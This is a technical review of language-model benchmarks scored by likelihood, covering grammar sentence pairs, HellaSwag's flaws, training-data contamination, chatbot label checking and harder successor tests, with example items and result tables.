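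More likely, models of this size have already learned most of what ordinary text teaches about these contrasts, and their margins have settled near the values that best predict that text. Researchers could test this by measuring how often people write each kind of error relative to the correct form and comparing those ratios with the models' margins.

A model can become more sensitive to every contrast and still score lower overall. Suppose a benchmark has two equally large paradigms, and a model passes 98% of the pairs in the first and 25% in the second, where a common wording favours the wrong sentence. Its average is 61.5%. Suppose a stronger model's average margins are 20% further from zero in both paradigms, with the same spread. If the margins are normally distributed, the stronger model would pass 99.3% of the first and 20.9% of the second, so the average would fall to 60.1%.

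Better prediction doesn't guarantee a higher score in other comparisons either. In *Finding Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet (2024) trained LSTMs and transformers on texts with certain constructions filtered out. The transformers predicted text better, but their BLiMP scores did not differ significantly from those of the LSTMs. Some of the transformers' advantage may have come from predicting words shared by both sentences of a pair, which would not affect the margin.

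Size is also a poor guide to how much a model has learned about a particular language. On *BLiMPPI*, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 averaged 93.5% across the 33 languages, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 90.9%. The developers of the two best families, Gemma and Apertus, had put the most emphasis on covering many languages in training. The other three families tended to score higher on languages that are more common on the web.

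## Which flaws in the items let models score without the tested skill?

A model can pass an item without using the skill it tests if the right sentence contains a more familiar phrase, the wrong endings are badly written, or the model read the right text during training. Researchers have measured all of these problems, and their size varies a lot between benchmarks. Some researchers have also used language models to find faulty items, which can introduce another bias.

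### Pairs that a five-word window can solve

The simple rules that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote for BLiMP worked partly because each template repeats one sentence structure. Real sentences vary much more, but a model limited to five words at a time still passes 63% of the pairs in *BLiMPPI*, which come mostly from real sentences.

The benchmark has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages. Each contains a polarity item, such as "ever" or "anymore", and a licenser, the negation or other element that makes the item acceptable. It also covers languages such as Polish, where the word for "nobody" normally requires a negated verb. The developers made the pairs in three steps:

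1. They listed the polarity items of each language, using linguists' descriptions where these existed. Elsewhere, a program searched treebanks for words that occur mostly near negation or other licensers.
2. A program found sentences containing these items and used the grammatical annotation to locate the licenser, which can be in a different clause.
3. It removed or changed the licenser and left the polarity item in place.

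| Change | Acceptable sentence | Altered sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the negation | It suddenly did not seem to matter anymore. | It suddenly did seem to matter anymore. |
| Replace the licenser | I had hardly ever spoken to him before. | I had easily ever spoken to him before. |
| Turn a question into a statement | Have you sent this to congress yet? | You have sent this to congress yet. |
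| Change the verb ending (Turkish) | Ahmet hiçbir şey yapmadı. ("Ahmet didn't do anything.") | Ahmet hiçbir şey yaptı. |

The developers then trained a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from only the previous four, for each language. In most cases they used the equivalent of a gigabyte of English text. A pair is n-gram solvable if the model for its language gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

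"Hardly ever" is a common phrase and "easily ever" is not, so two neighbouring words are probably enough to solve the second pair in the table. They are not enough in a longer sentence such as "No woman who struggles with the condition of lactose intolerance ever drinks milk." The 5-gram model predicts "ever" from only the four words before it, "condition of lactose intolerance", so it gives "ever" the same probability whether the sentence began with "No" or "One".

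The next table gives accuracy on the 8,456 solvable pairs and the 4,356 that the 5-gram model got wrong. In the few remaining pairs, the 5-gram model gave both texts the same likelihood. The single-language Goldfish models were trained on either 100 megabytes or 1 gigabyte of text.

| Model | Solvable pairs (%) | Other pairs (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 100 MB | 93.5 | 73.6 | 19.9 |
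| Goldfish, 1 GB | 98.5 | 87.8 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1 | 81.5 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.9 | 90.0 | 6.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 97.9 | 94.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.9 | 96.1 | 2.8 |
| Average of 12 multilingual models | 94.5 | 87.7 | 6.8 |

No other factor the developers tested predicted accuracy as well. Accuracy differed by 0.3 points on average between languages that require a negated verb and those that don't. The amount of web text in a language mattered for only some model families. Every model did worse when the licenser was further from the polarity item, but this effect was weaker in larger models.

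Solvability probably predicts errors better than distance does because it also reflects how familiar the exact words are. For example, a licenser can be right next to a polarity item in a combination that people rarely write. The ranking of factors is approximate because the developers measured some as differences in accuracy and others as correlations, and did not test them all together.

Gemma 3 27B passed 96.1% of the pairs that the 5-gram model fails, even though local word frequencies usually favour the wrong sentence in those pairs. It must use information from further away or some more general pattern, so the gap doesn't mean that large models rely on five-word patterns. The evidence is weaker for the smaller Goldfish model, whose overall score of 86.5% depends heavily on the pairs that the 5-gram model solves. However, its score of 73.6% on the rest may be too low an estimate of what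 it has learned, because that group excludes the pairs where local frequencies help.

Whether the 5-gram model can solve a pair also depends on the language. The model works with whole words, but Persian attaches its negation to the verb. It scored only 34.1% on Persian, although the multilingual models averaged 93.6% on the pairs it failed. In seven languages, the developers made some wrong sentences by replacing the licenser and others by deleting it. The 5-gram model passed 71.6% of the replacement pairs and 60.0% of the deletion pairs, perhaps because deletion makes the wrong sentence shorter. The multilingual models' scores differed much less, at 93.1% and 90.8%.

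One faulty rule produced items that tested the wrong thing. To remove a licenser, the program changed "without" to "with", which produced "They sat there for a short time with saying anything". A model could reject this sentence because "with saying" is bad English, even if it had learned nothing about "anything". The only English auditor flagged 9 of 30 pairs, the highest rate of any language. The developers then limited the rule to cases where a noun phrase follows "without". They also removed all pairs with "anyone", because sentences such as "She talks to anyone" are acceptable.

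### Wrong endings that look wrong without the question

GPT, a 2018 model that made many mistakes, wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues examined all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set, the part most testers use. For each question, they told Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google chatbot, which ending was supposed to be correct and had it look for flaws.

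| Flaw | All questions (%) | From video captions (%) | From WikiHow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language error in the question | 30.9 | 46.1 | 23.6 |
| Language error in the correct ending | 24.1 | 17.3 | 27.3 |
| Language error in at least one wrong ending | 68.6 | 54.6 | 75.2 |
| At least one wrong ending that is nonsense by itself | 85.1 | 67.8 | 93.3 |
| More than one correct ending | 8.0 | 11.7 | 6.2 |

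One of the nonsensical endings recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". A model can reject it without knowing the question is about cars.

Two people annotated 100 of the questions to check the chatbot's work. In judging language errors in the wrong endings, the chatbot agreed with one person 72% of the time and the other 69%, about as often as they agreed with each other (73%). The 68.6% is therefore a reasonable estimate, although even careful readers disagree about many cases.

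The 85.1% is much less certain. The chatbot agreed with one person on 79% of the questions and with the other on only 47%, while the two people agreed with each other on 40%. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was −0.24. They evidently defined nonsense differently, so the true rate depends heavily on the definition.

Chizhov and colleagues ran a more direct test that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the endings. They removed the question text and had ten models choose among the endings by mean log-probability per token. The figures without the question in this table are sums of their published shares.

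| Model | Accuracy with the question (%) | Accuracy without it (%) | Same choice both times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45 | 37 | 71 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62 | 47 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84 | 62 | 71 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 87 | 65 | 74 |

Qwen picked the right ending for 84% of items when it saw the question and 62% when it saw only the endings. Guessing would score 25%. On about 18% of items, all ten models picked the right ending without the question. Results were similar when "Lorem ipsum", a standard filler text, replaced the question.

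On average, 68% of the models' choices, right or wrong, stayed the same when the story was removed. This average includes two runs in which the larger models typed the number of an ending. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the story doesn't play a decisive role in those cases. That goes a little too far, because if the right ending both follows from the story and is the best written, a model will choose it with or without the story, even if it used the story the first time. The drop in accuracy is easier to interpret, and it was substantial, at 22 points for each of the two large models.

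Language errors in the wrong endings seem to make questions easier. Llama 3.2 1B scored 65% on questions with such errors, which implies about 55% on the others. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the figures are 86% and about 80%. But some of the difference may come from the source of the questions. WikiHow questions have more of these errors and are easier for every model, possibly also because their endings are longer and contain more information.

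Scores are also biased by the length of the endings. The first tokens of a text are usually the hardest to predict, so longer endings tend to have a higher mean log-probability per token. Llama 3.2 1B was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% of the time otherwise. In half of the questions, the shortest ending is more than 17% shorter than the longest. Using the total log-probability instead favors shorter endings, and dividing the total by the number of bytes doesn't remove the length bias.

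Unlike bad grammar in the wrong endings, a model's preference for long endings probably adds few points overall. The correct ending is the longest in about 23% of questions, close to the 25% expected by chance, so the preference hurts about as often as it helps. It mostly makes the score noisier, and it could change the ranking of models that have it to different degrees.

Other benchmarks vary in how much their answer options reveal about the correct answer. Chizhov and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B on three of them. In PIQA, the model chooses between two solutions to a practical problem. Global PIQA is a newer, manually corrected version in many languages. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two words fits a blank.

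| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | With the question (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 79.2 | 64.6 |
| PIQA | 50 | 86.4 | 77.1 |
| Global PIQA, English | 50 | 84.6 | 79.7 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 58.9 | 49.8 |

WinoGrande's options are single words that give no clue to the answer without the sentence, and accuracy is at chance when the model sees only the options. In Global PIQA, the model could still answer without the question after the language errors were corrected. The English part has only 100 questions, so its figures are rough, but the result suggests that a wrong solution can be implausible even without the question, however well written it is.

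The problem also affects the lettered format, in which the model sees all the options together. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, used this format but replaced every token of the question with a mask symbol. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each benchmark. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell only from 73.3% to 58.0%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it fell from 91.4% to 40.5%, and on CommonsenseQA from 83.4% to 26.7%, which is almost chance. HellaSwag is therefore unusually easy to answer from the options alone, with either scoring method. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) also reports high accuracy from the options alone on several popular benchmarks.

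### Using language models to check the labels

Native speakers sometimes reject a benchmark's label. Tang and Qu call a label unsupported when at most half of the judges chose the intended sentence. By this definition, 19 of 348 pairs in BLiMP and 112 of 1,693 in the Quebec French benchmark QFrBLiMP had unsupported labels.

Checking every pair with people is expensive, so Tang and Qu tested whether chatbots could do it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna each judged every pair in two ways. In the forced-choice version, the chatbot saw both sentences and picked the more natural or better written one. In the rating version, it scored each sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing the other one nearby, and a pair was flagged unless the intended sentence got the higher rating.

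To compare the chatbots with people, the researchers repeatedly picked one, three or five judges at random and used the rest to decide which labels had support.

| Checker | Unsupported BLiMP labels caught (%) | Unsupported French labels caught (%) | Agreement with the majority on BLiMP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 47 | 50 | 86.9 |
| Majority of five people | 44 | 49 | 93.4 |
| Gemini, forced choice | 9 | 41 | 95.3 |
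| GPT-6 Luna, forced choice | 17 | 38 | 93.7 |
| Claude, forced choice | 20 | 46 | 94.0 |
| Gemini, ratings | 39 | 75 | 90.1 |

The forced-choice chatbots score higher than five people in the last column, but high agreement is easy to reach when most labels are right. A checker that approved every BLiMP label would agree with the majority about 94.5% of the time and catch none of the 19 unsupported labels.

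The low detection rates also mean that, when asked to choose, the chatbots picked the benchmark's answer on 80% to 91% of the BLiMP pairs where speakers did not. A model can gain points this way without judging sentences as speakers do. It may have learned the standard grammar that the benchmark follows, including rules that many people ignore.

One person is also an unreliable checker. Only about 16% of the BLiMP pairs that a single judge flagged had unsupported labels, compared with 21% to 36% of those flagged by the forced-choice chatbots. On a measure that combines missed labels with false alarms, the best chatbot did slightly better than one person and worse than three people. With only 19 unsupported pairs, the gap between the chatbot and three people could easily be due to chance.

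Tang and Qu then examined how deleting the pairs a chatbot flags changes a benchmark. They fixed their method in advance and used Gemini's ratings as the main filter. They tested ten models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, scoring them by total log-probability. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the models were 18.9 points less accurate on the flagged ones than on the others. Deleting all the flagged pairs raised the models' average score by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random had no effect.

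Both figures mostly reflect the French data, because the filter flagged 341 supported pairs in QFrBLiMP and only 23 in BLiMP, and Tang and Qu weighted the two benchmarks accordingly. In QFrBLiMP, the filter deleted 426 pairs, only 85 of which had unsupported labels, and kept 27 that it should have deleted. Every model scored higher on this filtered version than on one filtered by the human judges, by 3.4 points on average. On BLiMP, the two filtered versions gave the same average score.

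At most 2 of the 45 pairs among the ten models swapped places in the ranking, so filtering with a chatbot does little harm if the only aim is to rank models. It is a bigger problem if the aim is to measure how close the models are to human performance.

Some pairs are hard for everyone, which may explain much of the 18.9-point difference. The models scored 13.7 points lower on pairs flagged by one randomly chosen person, and 21.7 points lower on pairs flagged by a majority of three people. The forced-choice chatbots provide stronger evidence of a shared bias, because they flagged about as many pairs as three people did, yet the models scored 27.5 to 30.4 points lower on those pairs.

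Tang and Qu suggest that the chatbots and the tested models learned from similar text and so rate the same sentences poorly. In one French pair, 92% of the judges preferred "copinages" to the English loanword "plugs". Only two of the ten models rated the "copinages" version as more likely, and six of the seven chatbot checks flagged the pair. This pair tests vocabulary more than grammar, and "copinages" may be rarer in the training text. So some of the deleted pairs may be poor tests of grammar even though human judges agree with their labels.

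When the experiment was repeated on 756 Dutch pairs, again with the method fixed in advance, the difference was 13.4 points. Deleting the flagged pairs raised scores by only 1.6 points more than deleting pairs at random, because the filter flagged fewer pairs. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them.

### Test items in the training data

Models can also score well because the answers were in their training data, a problem called leakage or contamination. Benchmark files are often public, and many items, such as HellaSwag's WikiHow questions, come from texts that were already online. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English models, found that some filters meant to select high-quality training text also increase the proportion of leaked test items. The amount of leakage varies between benchmarks. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), only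 about 1.1% of WinoGrande's validation set appears online or in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence of how training on test questions affects likelihood scores, in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*. They trained models from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla-optimal amount. To the training data they added questions with their correct answers from seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. Different groups of questions appeared 4 times, 12 times or more often, and 10,000 questions never appeared. The models then chose answers by likelihood.

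| Parameters | Never seen (%) | Seen 4 times (%) | Seen 12 times (%) | Seen 144 times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies of the test questions in the training text were enough to raise the largest model's accuracy by more than 15 points. But the effect can fade as a model trains on more text. When the smallest model trained on 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, 12 copies spread through it had no detectable effect. In another run, the researchers added the questions early and then continued training on clean text. After five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of clean text, even the effect of 144 copies had disappeared.

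Bordt and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a larger model, a partly trained version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters. Showing it benchmark questions four times raised accuracy by 17 points on average, but continuing normal training for 13% of the remaining time removed 87% of that gain. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) also found that models with up to 8 billion parameters memorised inserted texts less when the rest of the training data was larger or the texts came early in training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) confirms that later training can erase the effect of leaked benchmark questions.

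Most current models train on far more data than the Chinchilla amount, so a few stray copies of a question may have little effect on their scores. But copies of a popular benchmark can appear on many websites and recur throughout training, and Bordt and colleagues found that this kind of repetition had the most lasting effect.

Estimates for finished commercial models are harder to interpret because they usually compare questions that overlap with the training data to questions that don't, and the two groups may differ in difficulty. The developers of Llama 3 estimated that leakage might have added up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, flagged 29% of PIQA's questions as overlapping. Accuracy was 3 points lower on the clean questions, but the overlapping ones may have been easier.

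Leakage is also unlikely to explain most of what Chizhov and colleagues found on HellaSwag. Memorising the correct endings could explain why a model still chooses them without the question, but not why it repeats its wrong choices. For Pythia, more than half of the unchanged choices were wrong. The argument is weaker for Qwen 2.5 32B, where wrong choices made up only 12 of the 71 percentage points of unchanged choices.

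If test texts leak into a model's training data, whether its score rises depends on which text in each pair leaked. Suppose a model fails a pair because it gives the right text a log-probability of −30 and the wrong one −29. Training on the right text alone might raise that text to −24. The wrong text shares most of its words, so it would rise too, but perhaps only to −25, and the model would now pass. Training equally on both texts might raise each by 6, to −24 and −23, and the model would still fail.

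Leakage of only the right text is a particular risk for HellaSwag, and for grammar benchmarks such as *BLiMPPI* that alter existing sentences. The original sentence may be on many web pages, while the altered version exists only in the benchmark. Bordt and colleagues tested this kind of leakage, so the large gains they found apply most directly to these benchmarks.

Developers can try to exclude sentences that models have already seen. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian benchmark, did this by checking the least probable tokens in each grammatical sentence. If even these were fairly predictable to a model, the sentence was treated as likely training data, and only sentences that were not flagged for any of the 25 models were kept. The method needs no access to the training text, but it may also remove sentences that are merely simple. Wei and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from a finished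 model whether it memorised a sentence because the sentence was simple or because it appeared often.

Scripts generated both sentences of every BLiMP pair, so a web page that contains one was probably copied from the benchmark and contains the other too. The benchmark's files label the good and bad sentences, but the usual test presents each sentence without its label, so memorising the labels should help little. If leakage gave models a large advantage, scores should have risen since the benchmark became public in 2019, but left-to-right models scored by total log-probability have hardly improved on GPT-2's 81.5%.

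## What harder tests have been built, and do they stay hard?

Researchers have tried to make likelihood comparison harder by using rarer words, testing what a construction means, rewriting existing questions, and choosing pairs on which models disagree. Wrong labels and awkward wording also lower scores, so a lower score doesn't prove that a test is better. The added difficulty is more likely to come from the skill being tested if models lose accuracy and people don't.

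### BLiMP's grammar with rarer words

For FreqBLiMP, White and Arase rebuilt all 67 BLiMP paradigms at three levels of word frequency, with 1,000 pairs per paradigm at each level. They kept the templates but chose new nouns, verbs and adjectives, many of them from a public dictionary database. The examples below come from a paradigm that tests which verbs can be used in the passive.

| Level | Occurrences per million words | Example |
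|---|---|---|
| Common | 3 to 320 | Andrea isn't avoided / responded by Irene. |
| Rare | 0.25 to 1.6 | All fitters are lauded / toiled by most laymen. |
| Very rare | 0.016 to 0.16 | These enterprisers were lugged / lolled by the gasman. |

Accuracy by total log-probability was lower on very rare words than on common ones, by 0.6 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 2.6 points for Gemma 4 31B. The drops for the other five base models were between these two. The chat version of Gemma 4 31B, which had the best yes-or-no score, fell only from 89.0% to 87.6%.

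Some contrasts changed much more than average. The next table gives the mean accuracy of six base models with common words and with very rare ones.

| Contrast | Example with very rare words | Total (%) | Yes or no (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which noun "herself" refers to | Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself. / A bhikkhuni imagines every songster edifies herself. | 65.3 → 55.4 | 90.5 → 72.6 |
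| Passive verbs | These enterprisers were lugged / lolled by the gasman. | 79.9 → 65.8 | 91.4 → 76.3 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | This gamine who had homogenized most zombis has / have whopped some galangals. | 65.5 → 74.6 | 82.3 → 87.3 |

The first two contrasts depend on facts about particular words. A model must have learned that a bhikkhuni is a Buddhist nun, or that "loll" takes no object, and neither fact follows from a general rule of grammar. For agreement, the noun endings are enough. Rare words even help there, because they remove misleading phrases. In a version with common words, "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the wrong verb would produce the natural-sounding "sergeants have", whereas "zombis have" is much less familiar.

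People also had trouble with the rare words. Three native speakers judged pairs from eight paradigms in which the models' accuracy had fallen. They answered "cannot decide" 15.6% of the time with common words and 32.5% with very rare ones, and in over half of the latter cases they said they didn't know some of the words. When they did decide, their accuracy fell from 97.7% to 87.7%. On the same pairs, the models' yes-or-no accuracy fell by 6.7 points, or by 4.2 after White and Arase removed pairs that fewer than two of the three speakers supported. In three paradigms where the models' accuracy had been stable, people's accuracy stayed at about 98%.

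So the added difficulty comes mostly from vocabulary, with some noise from unclear items. It also does little to separate the models. The saturation index is 0.88 for common words and still high, at 0.75, for very rare ones.

The effect may be small partly because these words are rare only by human standards. A typical word in the very rare set occurs about 70 times per billion words, so it would appear about 700,000 times in the training data of a model trained on 10 trillion words of similar text.

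### Words that are rare in the training text

Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025), in *LongTail-Swap*, instead counted how often each word occurs in a model's own training text. They used two collections, of 10 million and 100 million words, from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on roughly as much language as a person encounters while growing up. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, wrote sentences containing nouns and verbs of different frequencies. A program then swapped the chosen words between two sentences:

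- Right: "The cat is sleeping on the mat." Wrong: "The boat is sleeping on the mat."
- Right: "The boat is sailing on the sea." Wrong: "The cat is sailing on the sea."

A model that always preferred "cat" because the word is more common would pass the first pair and fail the second, so this preference can't raise its score above 50%. Without this balancing, only the meaning task's scores still rose reliably with word frequency.

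Algayres and colleagues tested eight model designs, each trained on both collections. The table shows how many points of accuracy the models lost on average between the most common and the rarest words, and how the gap between the best and worst model changed. A ratio of 2 means the gap was twice as wide for the rarest words.

| Task | Example | Loss, 10M / 100M words | Ratio of gaps, 10M / 100M words |
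|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The cat / boat is sleeping on the mat. | 31.9 / 29.1 | 1.44 / 3.80 |
| Word form | He couldn't sleep / sleeping last night. | 19.9 / 17.5 | 1.80 / 2.38 |
| Agreement | The strategist / strategists analyzes. | 12.6 / 7.9 | 0.90 / 1.26 |

Rare words therefore separate these models, especially on tests of meaning. The losses are much larger than on FreqBLiMP. Here the rarest words appeared only once in the training text, and some word forms never appeared. The models were also small, with about 125 to 150 million parameters.

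LongTail-Swap can also detect differences that BLiMP misses. Algayres and colleagues trained the same model design on 100 million words with different tokenisers. A version that read single letters scored 85.7% on LongTail-Swap, and one that read whole words scored 79.6%. On BLiMP, the whole-word version scored slightly higher, at 73.8% against 72.1%. Reading letters helps with grammar because the model can use an ending such as "-s" even on a word it has never seen.

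Meaning is difficult partly because it depends on memory of rare words. Putting a training sentence that contains the rare word before the test sentence raised accuracy on the rarest words by about 5 points on average.

The items are less reliable than the design. A program labelled the words as nouns or verbs, and it wrongly listed "lengthwise", "heliolatry" and "meathead" as rare verbs. Llama then filtered the sentences it had written, keeping a set only if it correctly answered four questions about that set. For the meaning task, the questions replaced the rare word with "blick" and gave one training sentence as a clue, so correct answers at least show that a reader could work them out. But this filter also removes the items that a strong model fails, so the test is unlikely to stay hard for models as good as Llama 3.1 405B.

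Using the method on a current commercial model would require access to its training text, which most developers don't release.

### What a construction means

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) uses about 43,000 pairs to test nine constructions that add meaning the other words in a sentence don't supply. For example, "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that helping Emma would be harder, and this meaning comes from "let alone" rather than from "help", "Lisa" or "Emma". Each text in a pair has a sentence with the construction followed by a sentence about its meaning, and only the second sentence differs between the two texts.

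In the table, Lisa and Emma stand in for the various names and nouns in the benchmark. The last column shows how often at least two of three native speakers chose the intended version.

| Construction | First sentence | Second sentence | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let alone | He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma. | Helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa. / Helping Lisa is more difficult than helping Emma. | 97.3 |
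| Causative "with" | Lisa covered Emma with a coat. | The one who received the coat is Emma / Lisa. | 97.3 |
| "Way" | Lisa pushed his way into the room. | He did so while moving / staying. | 98.2 |
| "The more, the more" | The harder you work, the stronger you become. Lisa works harder than Emma. | The one who becomes stronger is Lisa / Emma. | 100 |
| Conative | Lisa kicked at the ball. | Whether she succeeded in kicking the ball is unclear / clear. | 67.9 |
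| Two objects | Lisa bought Emma a gift. | The one who gave the gift is Lisa / Emma. | 100 |
| Caused motion | Lisa pulled Emma out of the water. | The one who got moved is Emma / Lisa. | 97.3 |
| Result | Lisa pushed Emma awake. | The one who became awake is Emma / Lisa. | 99.1 |
| Motion | Lisa ran into Emma. | The one who moved is Lisa / Emma. | 99.1 |

Oba and Sugawara scored open models by mean log-probability per token. Small models trained on about as much text as a child encounters performed near chance, although such models can do fairly well on BLiMP. GPT-2 with 345 million parameters reached 53.7%, and RoBERTa-large reached 67.4%. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters still had trouble with some constructions.

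GPT-5, a 2025 model, got most constructions right when the researchers put both versions in a prompt and asked which was more likely. They used prompts because OpenAI doesn't expose the probabilities needed for the usual test, so the result doesn't show how GPT-5 would have scored by likelihood.

CxMP also distinguishes stages of training that BLiMP doesn't. Oba and Sugawara tested checkpoints of OLMo 2. The model's BLiMP score reached about 80% after 50 billion tokens and then rose by only one or two points, while its CxMP score kept rising until the end of training, after 4 to 5 trillion tokens.

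Partway through training, the models seemed to rely on shortcuts. After "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", a model might favour "Gianna" both as the person who provided the receipt and as the person who received it. The benchmark includes questions about both roles and versions with the names swapped, which expose this bias. The bias was small early in training, when the models answered almost at random, then grew, and shrank again as their answers improved.

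People do very well on eight of the nine constructions, so most of the added difficulty comes from the skill being tested. The exception is conative sentences, where most speakers rejected the intended answer on about a third of the items. A low score on these sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand them.

Replacing the content words with invented ones made the test much harder. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell to slightly above chance on four constructions. Oba and Sugawara contrast this with an earlier study in which people could infer meaning from sentences such as "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax." That study measured people's judgments differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. The invented words may also be so unusual that the model's score understates what it has learned.

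### Rewritten commonsense questions

HellaSwag replaced SWAG, using better models to write and filter the wrong endings. *HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead changed the form of the questions, with seven variants of each of 1,600 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Qwen-Max, a model from Alibaba, wrote 24,260 candidate variants, and human checkers kept 11,200.

One original question describes a lady who walks to a barbell and grabs the pole. The right ending is "stands and lifts the weight over her head".

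| Variant | What the new question says or asks | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | The same scene in different words | rises and hoists the barbell above her head |
| Reversal | What happened before she lifted the weight? | She walked to the barbell and grabbed the pole. |
| Cause | Why did she lift it? | She is performing a weightlifting exercise. |
| Ordering | Put three sentences in order. | 2-1-3 |
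| Changed scenario | She changes her mind. "Instead of lifting the barbell, she" | swings and lands in her arms |
| Negation | "The lady will not" | swings and lands in her arms |
| No good answer | She has forgotten her gloves and postpones the workout. "The lady" | None of the above four options are suitable. |

Li and colleagues scored the open models by length-normalised likelihood and had the closed models write their answers. The newest of the 41 models are from 2024. These are some of the results on the English questions.

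| | How it answered | Original (%) | Variants (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Chose an option | 95.6 | 96.0 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | Wrote an answer | 88.6 | 70.2 | 18.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wrote an answer | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Wrote an answer | 87.8 | 60.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Likelihood | 72.0 | 47.8 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | Likelihood | 72.5 | 41.3 | 31.2 |

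Models lost about 20 to 30 points and people lost none. Li and colleagues conclude that the models don't truly understand the commonsense knowledge behind the questions. The gap looks like strong evidence of a missing skill, but the loss was uneven. Negation and changed scenarios accounted for more than half of it in almost every model, while restating the question, asking for a cause and reordering sentences did little harm.

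Average accuracy on negation was 9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models consistently scored wrong options higher. The published example suggests a reason. The intended answer produces an ungrammatical sentence, "The lady will not swings and lands in her arms", while two of the wrong options, "bend her knees and lift the barbell" and "adjust her grip and lift the weight", fit. A good predictor of English should therefore give the intended answer a lower likelihood than those two. Correcting the grammar might not change this, because writers seldom mention that someone will not do something absurd.

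The changed scenario has a similar problem. Its intended answer was originally a nonsensical wrong ending, and "pulls the barbell forward" seems to fit the new story better. In the last variant, "None of the above four options are suitable" is a very unlikely continuation of "The lady", especially if the prompt doesn't list the other options, as is normal when HellaSwag is scored by likelihood.

People can answer these questions because they see all the options and understand the task. Their high scores show that the questions are mostly answerable, but not that likelihood is a suitable way to score models on them. On the English variants, open models averaged 44.1% when scored by likelihood and 61.7% when they wrote out their reasoning after three worked examples.

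Likelihood scoring can't explain the closed models' losses, so some of the difficulty was probably real for models of that generation. We can't tell from the scores whether that difficulty remains for the models of late 2026.

### Pairs chosen because models disagree

Pairs that two models both pass don't show which model is better. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) therefore searched for "controversial sentence pairs", which two models rank in opposite orders. People then decide which model was right.

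Suppose models A and B take a test of 1,000 pairs. Both pass 930, both fail 20, A alone passes 40, and B alone passes 10. A scores 97% and B scores 94%. On the 50 pairs where they disagree, A scores 80% and B scores 20%. Exactly one model is right about each of these pairs, so their scores on them must add up to 100% and can't both be near 100%.

Golan and colleagues tested nine models, from one that uses only pairs of neighbouring words to GPT-2. All the sentences had eight words. The researchers found controversial pairs among existing sentences by searching for one sentence that the first model rated as fairly probable and the second as very improbable, and another for which the reverse was true. They also made new sentences by the following steps:

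1. Start with a natural sentence, n, and choose one model to accept the new sentence and another to reject it.
2. Replace one word with whichever of 29,157 words most reduces the sentence's probability under the rejecting model. The accepting model must still find the new sentence, s, at least as probable as n.
3. Move to another word and repeat until eight attempts in a row bring no improvement.
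4. Start again from n with the models' roles reversed. The two new sentences form a controversial pair.

The search in the second step can be written as:

minimise log P_reject(s), subject to log P_accept(s) ≥ log P_accept(n)

The search started from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" and produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". GPT-2 assigned the new sentence a much lower probability than the original, but ELECTRA, a model that uses context on both sides of a word, did not. With the models' roles reversed, the search produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling", which ELECTRA, but not GPT-2, rated much less probable than the original.

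A hundred English speakers then chose which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter. The kind of pair made a large difference:

| Pairs | Result |
|---|---|
| Random natural sentences | No significant differences between the nine models |
| Controversial natural sentences | Six models significantly below the noise ceiling |
| Controversial new sentences | Eight models significantly below the noise ceiling, and the three weakest far below 50% |
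| A natural sentence and a new one made from it | All nine models below 50% |

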